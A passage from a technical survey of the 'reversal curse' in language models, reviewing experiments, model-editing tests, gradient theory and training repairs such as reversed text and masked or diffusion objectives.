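A more serious problem is that nobody controlled these models' training data. Berglund and colleagues suspect that most texts mention the celebrity before the parent, which would make the gap a real case of the reversal curse. But a famous name may also be a better cue than an obscure one, regardless of the order in the training data. Newer models have a smaller gap on similar questions. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse.

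### Models trained from scratch

The experiments with invented people avoid that problem, but they rely on finetuning, which may not store facts as well as pretraining does.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by pretraining models from scratch on biographies they wrote for 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work.

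For half of the people, the models also trained on questions and answers that ran in reverse, from the details to the name. The test used the same kinds of questions about the other half. Accuracy stayed near zero even in the easiest version, where the question gave all six details and asked only for a first name. This was true whether the questions came after the biographies or alongside them, and whether each person had one biography or five in different words with the sentences shuffled. The result was the same for three model designs, and for models 5.5 times larger trained on 50 times as many people.

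The models had learned the biographies. With five shuffled versions per person, they correctly answered more than 96% of ordinary questions, such as where someone was born, about people on whom they had seen no questions. So they could use the facts in new wordings and new tasks, as long as the name came first. This is a good answer to the objection about finetuning, because pretraining stored the facts well but still did not make them reversible. The result is also another problem for the compressor account, because training on reverse questions about 50,000 people did not help the models answer such questions about the other 50,000.

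Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some details came before the name. They point out that a question that gives those details and asks for the name then follows the order of the training text, so it is no longer a reverse question.

Order mattered even within a single fact. A model could give someone's full date of birth and still struggle to give the year alone, because the biographies always put the month and day first. When every biography named the employer before the city where it was based, the model could give the employer and then the city, but did badly when it had to give the city first. The models seem to have needed the earlier words as a cue for the later ones, whereas a person who knows a full date of birth can go straight to the year.

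Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, because it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. Bible text has numbers both before and after each verse, so the model can recall both the number and the earlier verse in the forward direction.

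### Which training texts make an answer more likely

Both sets of experiments add facts to a model and test what it outputs. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead started from an answer and asked which training texts had made it more likely. An influence function uses calculus to estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given text had counted for slightly more in training, without retraining the model.

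Researchers noticed the effect of order by accident. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training texts all mentioned the first president before giving the name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote sentences about an invented country and measured how much each would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that ended with the name had a consistently strong influence, even when they used quite different words, while sentences that began with the name had a much weaker one.

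The influence of the name-first sentences wasn't zero, but all of it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff". When Grosse and colleagues deleted everything about the presidency from those sentences, the influence stayed the same. Learning from the name-first sentences would therefore make the name more familiar without linking it to the office.

The effect also appears in translation. Training texts with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation helped a 52-billion-parameter model translate from English into Mandarin. Swapping the two halves generally cut the texts' influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example the influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English half added little after the swap.

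These measurements concern pretrained models and, in part, their real training data, where the finetuning experiments are weakest. But influence functions are approximations. They describe small changes around the model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes that the method can't capture. Allen-Zhu and Li's models still didn't generalise this way after a full training run, which makes that possibility less likely for similar text.

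### Changing a fact in one direction

Researchers can also test whether two questions draw on the same stored fact by altering the fact and seeing which answers change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method for this called ROME, which changes one feed-forward layer so that the internal pattern for a subject, such as the Space Needle, retrieves new information. The new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of tests on GPT-2 XL, after rounding, and in 96.4% of cases when the wording changed.

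The edits changed facts in one direction only. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured this for nine editing methods and five models. In one example, an edit makes Paris the capital of England, so the edited model should answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. After edits with the AlphaEdit method, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 gave the new answer 98.45% of the time in the direction of the edit and 0.88% of the time in reverse.

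The simple matrix from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose it holds one entry from Paris to France and another from England to London. An edit that replaces France with England as the output for Paris is

W′ = W + Φ(Paris) (Φ(England) − Φ(France))ᵀ

With Paris as the cue, the score of England rises from 0 to 1 and the score of France falls from 1 to 0. With England as the cue, the added term is zero because Φ(England) is perpendicular to Φ(Paris), so every score stays the same and London still has the highest.

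This evidence is weaker than the 0.88% figure suggests, because Xu and colleagues chose facts for which the model already had an established answer in reverse. The model had to prefer "Paris" over "London", whereas no established answer competed with "Daphne Barrington". Such competition clearly matters, since Llama 3 answered only 51.78% of the reverse questions correctly even when the researchers put the new fact into the prompt instead of the weights. GPT-3, by contrast, could reverse invented facts in a prompt almost perfectly.

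The other difficulty is that an editing method may itself create a one-way entry. ROME attaches new information to the pattern for one subject, so it would be surprising if a different cue retrieved it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that learn by masked training and so can use text on both sides of a gap. Even in these models, an edit fitted to one cue can fail in reverse. One-way edits therefore show that the reverse answer doesn't depend on the entry that the edit changed, but they are weaker evidence about what ordinary training stores.

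### Should a model reverse "A is B" at all?

Some linguists would reject the premise of these tests. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. For example, people say that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness to get others to take mental illness seriously, and the reversed sentence means something very different. A model trained on ordinary language might therefore be right not to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

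This is a fair criticism of the claim that the curse is a failure of logic, but it is weaker against the experiments. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit exactly one person, and the sentences were evidently clear enough to reverse, since GPT-3 reversed them when they were in the prompt.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the meaning of a relation from the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. For most people, the text stated each relationship both ways, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For the test people, it stated only "A is the father of B".

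Zhu and colleagues then asked two kinds of questions. "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the counterpart of "father", but keeps A before B, as in training. The best models got more than 95% of these right. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same word as the training sentence but puts B first, and accuracy was far lower. The drop was about as large for symmetric relations such as friendship, where "A is a friend of B" and "B is a friend of A" mean the same thing. The models had learned what the relations mean but still couldn't use the facts in the other order. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

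The models were small and their sentences came from templates, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary text. But the experiment rules out the explanation that reversal fails only because models misread "is" or don't know which relations are reversible.

### People and backward recall

People also find some things harder in reverse. Most can recite the alphabet or a poem much faster forwards than backwards. Berglund and colleagues discuss research on this, including Li and Lewandowsky (1995), who found that changing the visual and spatial features of what people studied affected backward recall but not forward recall, so the two may depend on different mechanisms.

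If people have the same limitation, we can learn little from the reversal curse about what is peculiar to language models. However, reciting a sequence backwards is a different task from naming the person who fits a description. The test with *Pride and Prejudice* resembles backwards recitation, and few readers could supply the preceding sentence either. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to make the comparison fairer by using Chinese idioms and poems, with reverse questions that they thought many secondary-school graduates in China would find simple. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had great difficulty with them.

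Laboratory studies of paired items come closer to the experiments with invented people. Participants learn to choose B when they see A, and the experimenter then checks whether they choose A when they see B. According to Navarro and Wasserman's *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (2025), nearly all earlier studies were flawed because they had unintentionally trained the backward pairs as well, or had shown both items at the same time. Navarro and Wasserman removed the backward training in one experiment, and in another they also put a one-second gap between the items. Participants still showed robust backward associations.

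Baboons that learn an association in one direction also form a weak association in the other. In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, the animals learned pairs of images in one order and then had to learn pairs in the reverse order. They needed about a third less training when the reversed pairs matched what they had learned, and about three-quarters more when the pairs conflicted with it. Their first answers were barely better than chance, at 54.1% against 50%.

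The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree, but it is large. People are slower or less accurate in reverse, while GPT-3 showed no measurable benefit from forward training when tested in reverse. In an online discussion of the paper, Berglund and colleagues suggested that people have a milder form of the problem because of how they learn facts. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film can think about the film and its director together, and so may store the link both ways. A model in training also has the whole sentence available, but the training objective rewards it only for predicting later words from earlier ones.

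### Some models that do reverse

Allen-Zhu and Li went too far in concluding that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, the training text included every relation, such as husband, mother and son. For the rest, it left out the statements about mothers and fathers, but the statements about sons and daughters contained the same information in the other order.

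They trained 27 models that differed in their random starting point and in weight decay, a setting that pushes a model's weights towards zero, which discourages memorising each fact separately. Every model learned its training text perfectly. With little or no weight decay, all of them failed on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some still failed and others got nearly all of them right.

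Kim and colleagues compared one model of each kind. In the successful model, a single matrix M for each relation could predict from the internal patterns for two people, s and o, whether the relation held between them:

score = sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s

The two expressions are always equal, so flipping the matrix for "husband" gives a matrix for "wife" without storing anything more. This worked when the researchers tested it on the model's own patterns. Editing a fact in this model also updated the reverse fact, which did not happen in the model that had failed to reverse facts.

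This looks like a fact stored once and used in both directions. But the families formed a small closed world with only eight relations, and each person appeared in many facts, at the start of some sentences and the end of others. Even with this setup, success depended partly on luck.

### What is left of each account

The lookup-table account predicted these results most accurately, including the equal probabilities of correct and random names. The high forward scores on new wordings rule out only the crudest version of this account, in which a model stores exact strings of text. But the account must allow that training can sometimes produce a different kind of storage, as in the family experiment.

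The results rule out the ideal version of the compressor account. A model that always found the shortest code would have learned to reverse from 1,000 instructions or 50,000 biographies. The results still allow the weaker claim that training finds some of the regularities that shorten the text and misses others. That claim is useful only if there is an independent way to predict which ones training will miss.

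The reversal experiments contradict the simplest version of the world-model account, in which training on text about someone creates a single record that the model can retrieve by name or by description. A weaker version remains possible, in which models build such records only for people and things that appear often in the training data, in many contexts and both before and after their descriptions. Tests with invented facts would then understate what models can do with familiar ones. But familiarity alone isn't enough, since GPT-4 could name a famous person's mother but, given the mother's name, often failed to name her famous child.

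None of these experiments shows how a model stores a fact it has seen in both orders. It could have one entry that works in both directions or a separate entry for each direction, and its answers would be the same in either case.

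## Why learning one direction does not teach the other

Berglund and colleagues briefly sketched why the reverse direction fails. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would also make sense to change the representation of B to carry information about A, but they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

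This explains why a model need not learn the reverse fact, but not why it can't. If the model had already learned to store information about A and B symmetrically, the same short-sighted update would help in both directions. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote. Later researchers have examined more closely how a training step changes the weights, what next-token prediction requires a model to learn, and how a model represents the people and things it reads about.

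### One training step, worked through

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned the idea into mathematics. They began with a model simple enough to follow by hand, which reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed vector, and a matrix Θ holds everything the model learns:

score of y after x = xᵀ Θ y

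p(y | x) = exp(score of y after x) / Σ exp(score of v after x), summed over all tokens v

The second line turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces the loss, −log p(y | x), which is zero if the model is certain of the right token and grows as that token becomes less probable. One training step of size η on the pair (x, y) changes the matrix by

ΔΘ = η x (y − ȳ)ᵀ

where ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gave each token.

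The effect is easiest to see with "one-hot" vectors, which have a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. The score of y after x is then a single number in the matrix, the entry in row x and column y. Suppose that there are m tokens and that all scores start out equal, so each token has a probability of 1/m. One step on (x, y) then does the following:

- Entry (x, y) rises by η(1 − 1/m).
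- Every other entry in row x falls by η/m.
- All other rows stay the same, including entry (y, x).

With 1,000 tokens and a step size of 1, one training step raises the probability of y after x from 0.1% to about 0.27%, and further steps bring it close to 100%. The probability of x after y depends only on row y, which training never changes, so it stays at 0.1%, the same as for any other token, however long training lasts. This matches the result of the reversal test on GPT-3.

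The main part of the update, x yᵀ, is also the term that represents a stored pair in an associative table. So in this model, gradient descent (the method that trains nearly all neural networks, in small repeated steps) builds a lookup table one entry at a time.

A standard approximation, which Jeon and colleagues use in their own analysis, shows what would have to be different for forward training to help in reverse:

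change in reverse loss ≈ −η (gradient of forward loss · gradient of reverse loss)

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the dot means multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Forward training improves the reverse prediction only if this total is positive, so the two predictions must depend on some of the same weights, and training on each must, on balance, move those weights in the same direction. In the one-hot model, the forward gradient is nonzero only in row x and the reverse gradient only in row y, so the total is zero.

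Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained on "John is tall" with a loss that treats both orders alike might also learn to write "tall is John". Most of what a language model has to learn depends on word order, so a general rule that every link works both ways would cause many errors.

### What the theorem covers

Real token vectors aren't one-hot, so Zhu and colleagues proved a more general result for random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to one another if they are long enough. The training data contains n pairs, such as authors and their books. All but one of the pairs appear in both orders, and the test is whether the model can reverse the remaining pair. With high probability, the following holds throughout training:

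reversal loss now / reversal loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1, but a smaller ε requires longer vectors. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a millionth of its starting value, the reversal loss is still at least 87% of its starting value. The training loss can become as small as you like while the reversal loss stays high, even when the model sees all the other facts in both directions. The result also covers models that start from pretrained weights, as long as their initial guesses about the facts in question are close to random.

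The theorem requires extremely long vectors. For 10 pairs, a vocabulary of 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 10²⁰ numbers per token, while real models use thousands. This requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than the curse, since Zhu and colleagues saw the same failure in experiments with short vectors.

A more serious limit is that the model has almost no way to learn from the other pairs. Its input is a single token, which leaves no place to state a relation. With one-hot vectors, training on one pair also never updates the row of weights that another pair needs. It would be surprising if such a model learned a general rule.

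The same paper proves a similar theorem for a one-layer transformer that reads sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds that of a random guess. Under the paper's assumptions, the prediction depends only on the first token, so the arrow has no effect and this model can't express a rule that connects the two relations either. Both theorems show that gradient descent teaches a lookup table only the direction it was trained on, but not that a deep transformer has to be a lookup table.

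The evidence for deeper models comes from experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer transformers from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order, representing each entity as a single token. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models had learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the untrained reversals. The scores linking each A to its B were high, but those in the untrained direction stayed close to zero. The result was the same when they changed the number of layers, vocabulary size or name length.

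### Learning only one breakdown of the probability

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put the blame on what next-token prediction asks for. There are two ways to break down the probability of a two-token text:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

The probability of a two-token text equals both p(x₁)p(x₂ | x₁) and p(x₂)p(x₁ | x₂). A text of D tokens has D! such factorizations, one for each order in which the tokens could be predicted, so a four-token text has 24. Next-token prediction trains the model on only the left-to-right factorization. A model can therefore have excellent estimates of p(x₁) and p(x₂ | x₁) but a useless estimate of p(x₁ | x₂). Kitouni and colleagues call this mismatch the "factorization curse" and treat the reversal curse as one example of it.

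In principle, the forward probabilities are enough to calculate the reverse ones. Suppose that 1,000 names are equally likely, and that the model gives Daphne Barrington's description a probability of 0.97 after her name and probabilities totaling 0.03 after the other 999 names. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the description belongs to Barrington is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.03), or 97%. But this calculation requires trying all 1,000 names, like looking for a number in a phone book sorted by name, and left-to-right training on name-first sentences never rewards a model for having a more direct route.

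If this explanation is right, adding a backwards copy of every text won't help when names have several tokens. Reversing the tokens turns "Daphne Barrington" into something like "Barrington Daphne", but the answer must give the name in its normal order. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with a version of the arbitrary-symbol test from *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* in which each key and value had several tokens. Next-token prediction again failed completely in reverse, and adding copies with the tokens reversed left the scores at 100% forward and 0% in reverse.

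After finetuning on Wikipedia passages, Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, answered 21% of forward questions correctly but only about 5% of reverse ones, roughly its reverse score before finetuning. Some of the passages' facts may well have appeared in the other order in its pretraining data, which would explain why the reverse score wasn't zero.

Kitouni and colleagues are clearly right that next-token prediction doesn't directly train the reverse answer, so a model has to generalise to reverse a new fact. Their description of the curse as "an inherent failure" of this objective goes further than that, because the objective doesn't explain why the model fails to generalise. Models often learn things that no single training example requires, and here they had other pairs in both directions to learn from.

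In the equation, p(x₁ | x₂) also describes a different task from the reversal test: it means filling the blank in "___ is B", while the test puts B first and has the model predict what comes next. Jeon and colleagues argue that learning the first task doesn't automatically teach the second, so the masked training objective alone doesn't explain why models trained with it do better at reversal.

### Recognising the same thing in two roles

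Wang and Sun think the main obstacle is how models represent entities. To test this, they gave each entity and each relation a single trainable vector instead of a name, and trained ordinary transformers to predict the last item of each fact, as in "Tom Smith, wife, Mary Stone". The facts used six pairs of inverse relations. Facts about one group of entities appeared in both directions during training. Facts about the rest appeared in only one direction, chosen at random, and they tested the models on the other.

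The models learned to reverse facts. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. A model that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1, and random guessing among thousands of entities scores close to 0. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 across models with 1 to 18 layers, trained with 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the two-way group. They generally rose with the number of entities. Wang and Sun reported each model's best result on the test facts at any point in training, which inflates the scores slightly but can't explain so large an effect.

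They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Transformers that predicted these names scored 0.0%, whatever their depth.

Wang and Sun relate this failure with names to the "binding problem" in neuroscience and psychology, the question of how a brain combines scattered information into a single thing. Someone who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and later about the political centre of the French Revolution will connect both descriptions to Paris. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers do this badly for two reasons.

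The first reason is that a model may represent the same person inconsistently. When it reads "Mary Stone" as the subject of a sentence, its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of her. When "Mary Stone" is the answer, a representation of her forms in the upper layers before the model produces the name. Nothing in next-token prediction requires the two representations to match. If they don't, the model can't use what it learned about Mary Stone as an answer when she is the subject, and it can't easily link two facts that are reverses of each other.

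The second is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose that a layer produces the representations a and b of two people, and that their names activate its units with strengths α and β. The units' output weights are shared, so a training step on both people changes a by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² gₐ − η (α · β) g_b

where −gₐ is the direction in which training should move a, and −g_b is the direction meant for b. The first term is the intended change. The second is spillover from the other person, and its size depends on how much the two patterns of activation overlap. If each name activates ten units with strength 1 and they have three units in common, then ‖α‖² is 10 and α · β is 3. For every 10 parts of its own update, a also receives 3 parts of the update meant for b. People with similar names are likely to overlap more, although the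 resemblance has nothing to do with the facts about them. The disturbance also builds up from layer to layer.

### Testing the two causes

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun used JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), a design that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model predicts an internal representation of the answer instead of its words. In Wang and Sun's version, a "recognition" module turns each name into a vector, and a "semantic" module above it uses the subject and the relation to predict the answer's vector. Training moves the prediction toward the vector that the recognition module produces for the correct answer and away from the vectors of other entities. An entity therefore has the same representation whether it is the subject or the answer.

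This was enough for the model to reverse facts about entities with two-token names, but deeper models performed worse. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks averaged over three runs.

| Recognition layers | Equal number of semantic layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

The decline would be expected if entanglement builds up across layers. Performance also dropped when more entities shared each token, and some of the deeper models scored close to zero with 20 entities per token.

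Deeper networks can be harder to train for other reasons, so Wang and Sun also tried to reduce entanglement directly. Widening the layers helped only a little. A memory layer in which each name activates its own few units helped a lot, although the recognition module had about as many weights as in the widened model. But an ordinary transformer with the same memory layer still failed. In this setting, separating the entities helped only once each entity had a consistent representation.

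The experiments are good evidence that both problems matter, but the solutions depend heavily on what Wang and Sun already knew. In effect, they did by hand much of the binding that they say transformers fail to learn. They had to tell the model where in the text to find each entity, and their memory layer assumes that every name belongs to a different entity. They expect the layer to hinder learning when one entity has several names.

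Wang and Sun also tested whether reversal is useful for more than answering questions backwards. Suppose a model learns that X is 5, that Y is 3 and that X plus Y is Z. To store the value of Z for later use, it has to connect Z as the answer to a sum with Z as the subject of a new fact, "Z is 8". The JEPA model with a memory layer learned this step, scoring 0.718, while ordinary transformers failed. On larger puzzles that required several such steps among hundreds or thousands of facts, it beat OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. The comparison isn't like for like, because Wang and Sun had trained their model specifically for this kind of puzzle. Still, the result shows that a model can build on facts it has inferred and stored in its weights.

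### Where the explanations conflict

Wang and Sun's results with one vector per entity contradict the claim that next-token prediction must fail at reversal. Those models were trained to predict the last item from the items before it, and their training data never included the tested facts in reverse. The JEPA results are weaker evidence because JEPA changes the objective as well as the representation.

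The conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results is harder to resolve. Their 24-layer transformers had one token per entity and still failed to learn the reverse direction, while even Wang and Sun's one-layer transformers succeeded. Wang and Sun used far more facts and trained for 3 million steps, either of which could explain the difference.

The roles that entities played in training may matter too. In Zhu and colleagues' data, each tested entity appeared in only one training sentence, so the model never had to predict anything from B before the test. Wang and Sun's entities took part in facts with six pairs of relations. If each entity appeared once per pair, about 97% of the tested entities would have been the subject of some training facts and the answer to others. Kim and colleagues trained models on invented families whose members also appeared in both roles, and some of those models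 learned to reverse too. But appearing in both roles isn't enough, since Wang and Sun's transformers failed on entities with two-token names.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts gives every candidate the same score in reverse, much as Zhu and colleagues had found. If the training data also includes statements of the form "A is A", the correct answer gets the highest score. These statements contain no information about which A goes with which B, but they help because gradient descent favours weights with a simple overall structure. The same theory uses this tendency to explain some out-of-context reasoning. With the added statements, the simplest structure includes a link from B back to A. The proof makes the task easier, however, by assuming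 that the model represents the inverse relation as the exact opposite of the forward one from the start.

The simplest version of the method, finetuning on sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", didn't teach a small pretrained Llama 3.2 model to reverse facts. After finetuning on sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with none after ordinary forward training. Accuracy was close to 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, but only about 10% for three-token names. This independently supports Wang and Sun's view that a model has more trouble with an entity when it must assemble the name from several pieces.

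Weight decay may also affect whether a model learns the reverse direction. Ma and colleagues' model got 55% of reverse questions right at the best weight decay setting, but only 12% when they halved it. Wang and Sun also used weight decay, and Kim and colleagues' family models never learned to reverse with little or none. But Zhu and colleagues used more weight decay than any of these groups and their models still failed, so weight decay alone isn't enough.

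The gradient explanation supports the lookup-table account, but this is partly because the models in the theorems are lookup tables by design. More generally, training on a fact in one direction can improve recall in the other only by changing weights that both directions use. The question is then when a model comes to use the same weights for both.

The factorization explanation adds little to the compressor account, which already implied that a reversal rule doesn't help compress the data when every fact appears in only one order. The factorization explanation doesn't explain why a model fails to learn the rule when many other facts appear in both orders and the rule would help. Wang and Sun's hypothesis gives a reason. It also helps predict that training will fail to teach the rule when names are long, when they share tokens and when the model is deep.

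The binding hypothesis counts against the world-model account but also partly supports it. A model may store a lot about Mary Stone as a subject and a lot about her as an answer without linking the two. If so, transformers can store a fact in a form that works in both directions, but ordinary training on names usually leaves them with two separate records of one person. Wang and Sun make the same criticism of repairs that show a model rearranged text, because "the two directions are still not stored as one integrated piece". If they are right, changing a repaired fact in one direction should leave the old answer unchanged in the other.

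## What is stored when the reversal failure is repaired

Wang and Sun suspect that a model that answers in both directions may still have stored the fact twice. Experimenters can check this in repaired models because they chose the extra training, so they can remove parts of it and see when the reverse answer disappears.

### Training on reversed text

The most direct repair adds text in the missing order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* trains a model on every text twice, once as written and once with its pieces in reverse order. The model still reads from left to right, so in the reversed copies it sees descriptions before names. After this training, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights could name 99.0% of invented celebrities from their descriptions, compared with 0% after ordinary finetuning. The original sentences all put the name first.

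The size of the pieces matters a great deal. Because word-by-word reversal also scrambles names, one version of the method keeps names whole and another cuts the text into random segments. The researchers tried each version on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, then gave the model all six details about a person and asked for the name:

| Reversed copies | Correct full name | Correct surname alone |
|---|---|---|
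| None | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Names kept whole | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.8% | 1.1% |

These models could mostly give only what had followed the person's details in their reversed text, which was the surname when the words were reversed and the first name when names stayed whole. A model that had worked out who the person was could presumably give either the full name or the surname. The same dependence on order exists in the forward direction, where Allen-Zhu and Li's models struggled to give a birth year without first giving the month and day. The repaired direction therefore looks like another ordinary forward association, learned from the reversed copies.

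Longer answers show the same pattern. When the original sentences put the description first and the test asked for the description, keeping names whole raised the 7-billion-weight model's score only from 4.0% to 6.0%. Using random segments, which could hold a whole description in its normal word order, raised it to 70.0%.

Reversed text can also teach a model false facts, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't mean that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains in which A points to B and B points to C. They asked what B points to and what points to B. A model trained on copies with the names swapped gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. Adding markers around the reversed copies, so the model could distinguish them from ordinary text, eliminated these errors.

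### Hiding tokens instead of moving them

Masked training leaves each sentence in its original order but hides some tokens for the model to fill in. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed that this kind of objective might avoid the curse, because the model can use later words to predict earlier ones.

Masked training repairs the reversal failure only if it hides enough of the text. BERT, Google's masked language model from 2018, hid about 15% of tokens. If training hides each token independently at that rate, a four-token name disappears completely about once in 2,000 times (0.15⁴), and otherwise part of the name remains as a clue. If training instead draws a new rate uniformly between 0 and 100% for each text, the whole name disappears one time in five on average (∫₀¹ r⁴ dr = 1/5). In Kitouni and colleagues' test with arbitrary symbols, a model trained at a fixed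 rate scored 21% forward and 22% in reverse, while one trained at varying rates scored 100% in both directions.

The varying rate also helped with 10,000 invented biographies. Given only a date of birth, the model recalled the full name 68% of the time, compared with 0% after next-token training. But the reverse score kept improving long after the forward score reached 100%. If the model had stored each fact once for both directions, the two scores would probably have risen more closely together.

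Masked diffusion models train in much the same way and generate text by filling in a sequence of blanks over several steps. They reverse facts better than left-to-right models. For example, when a question changed the order of the names, performance dropped for Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right models but not for the diffusion model they trained on facts about invented people.

Jeon and colleagues analysed a one-layer model to find out why practice on "___ is B" helps a masked model complete "B is ___". In their model, the score of A as the missing word is

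score of A = Σ αₓ · Y(A, x), summed over the tokens x in the text

Y(A, x) is a stored number that measures how strongly token x supports the answer A, regardless of x's position. The attention weight αₓ, which depends on position, determines how much x contributes to the prediction at the blank. Training the model to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A raises Y(A, B), and the model uses the same number to fill the blank in "B is ___".

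The gradients confirm this. For the stored numbers that belong to B, the product that decides whether forward training helps in reverse is

gradient of forward loss · gradient of reverse loss = α_fwd · α_rev · (p_fwd − e_A) · (p_rev − e_A)

where p_fwd and p_rev list the model's probabilities for every possible answer in the two sentences, and e_A is 1 for A and 0 for everything else. Both brackets are negative for A and positive for every other token, so every term in their product is positive. Practice on one sentence therefore lowers the loss on the other, at least for a small step. For the left-to-right models in the previous section, the corresponding product was zero.

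Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on a single order. The masked model got 34% to 56% of the reversed cases right, depending on text length, and the left-to-right model got none. They then changed how the masked model represents position. With a common method that adds position to each token's vector, which makes a token's contribution depend on its position, reverse accuracy on 10-token texts fell to 11.5%. With ALiBi, which leaves the vectors unchanged and only adjusts attention by distance, it rose to 99.8%. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the correct reversed answer also rose steadily during forward-only finetuning, though it stayed below the forward probability.

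This convincingly explains why the repair works, but it doesn't imply that the model stores one fact. In this theory, "forward" and "reverse" refer only to where the gap is, and the model predicts A from B in both cases. Predicting B from A uses a different number, Y(B, A), and nothing in the simplified model links the two. Masked training on "A is B" raises both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. So even in the theory, the model has two entries, each usable in either word order.

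### Taking the reverse prediction away

If the two directions of a fact are stored as separate entries, a model that never has to predict A during training should lose the reverse direction and keep the forward one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, directly tested whether the reverse direction is lost. They compared next-token prediction with two repairs. One was masked training. In the other, a left-to-right model read a copy of a sentence with some tokens hidden and learned to write out the complete sentence. If the copy hides A, the model has to work out A from B before writing it. The test used ordinary reverse prompts, with no copy of the sentence.

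They call the item that comes first in the training sentence, A, the source entity. The last column gives the scores when the source entity was never hidden during training.

| Dataset | Masked training | Left-to-right with masked copies | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

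Next-token prediction alone scored close to zero throughout. It failed even on the symbols, where the training set contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sentences, covering 1,000 entities, 20 relations and their inverses. Training included many reversed examples of each relation, but the models still couldn't reverse the 200 held-out facts. Each entity was a single symbol, so long names can't explain the failure. Wang and Sun's transformers did learn to reverse facts about one-token entities, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why only theirs succeeded.

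The first two columns don't show that masked training is the better repair, because the models differed as well as the training. For the nonsense comparisons and the celebrities, the masked model was a version of BERT with 340 million weights, and the left-to-right model was Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

The main result is that the models scored zero when training never hid A. Every training sentence about A and B contained both, and in the masked model attention could run in both directions between them, but this didn't help without training to predict A when it was missing.

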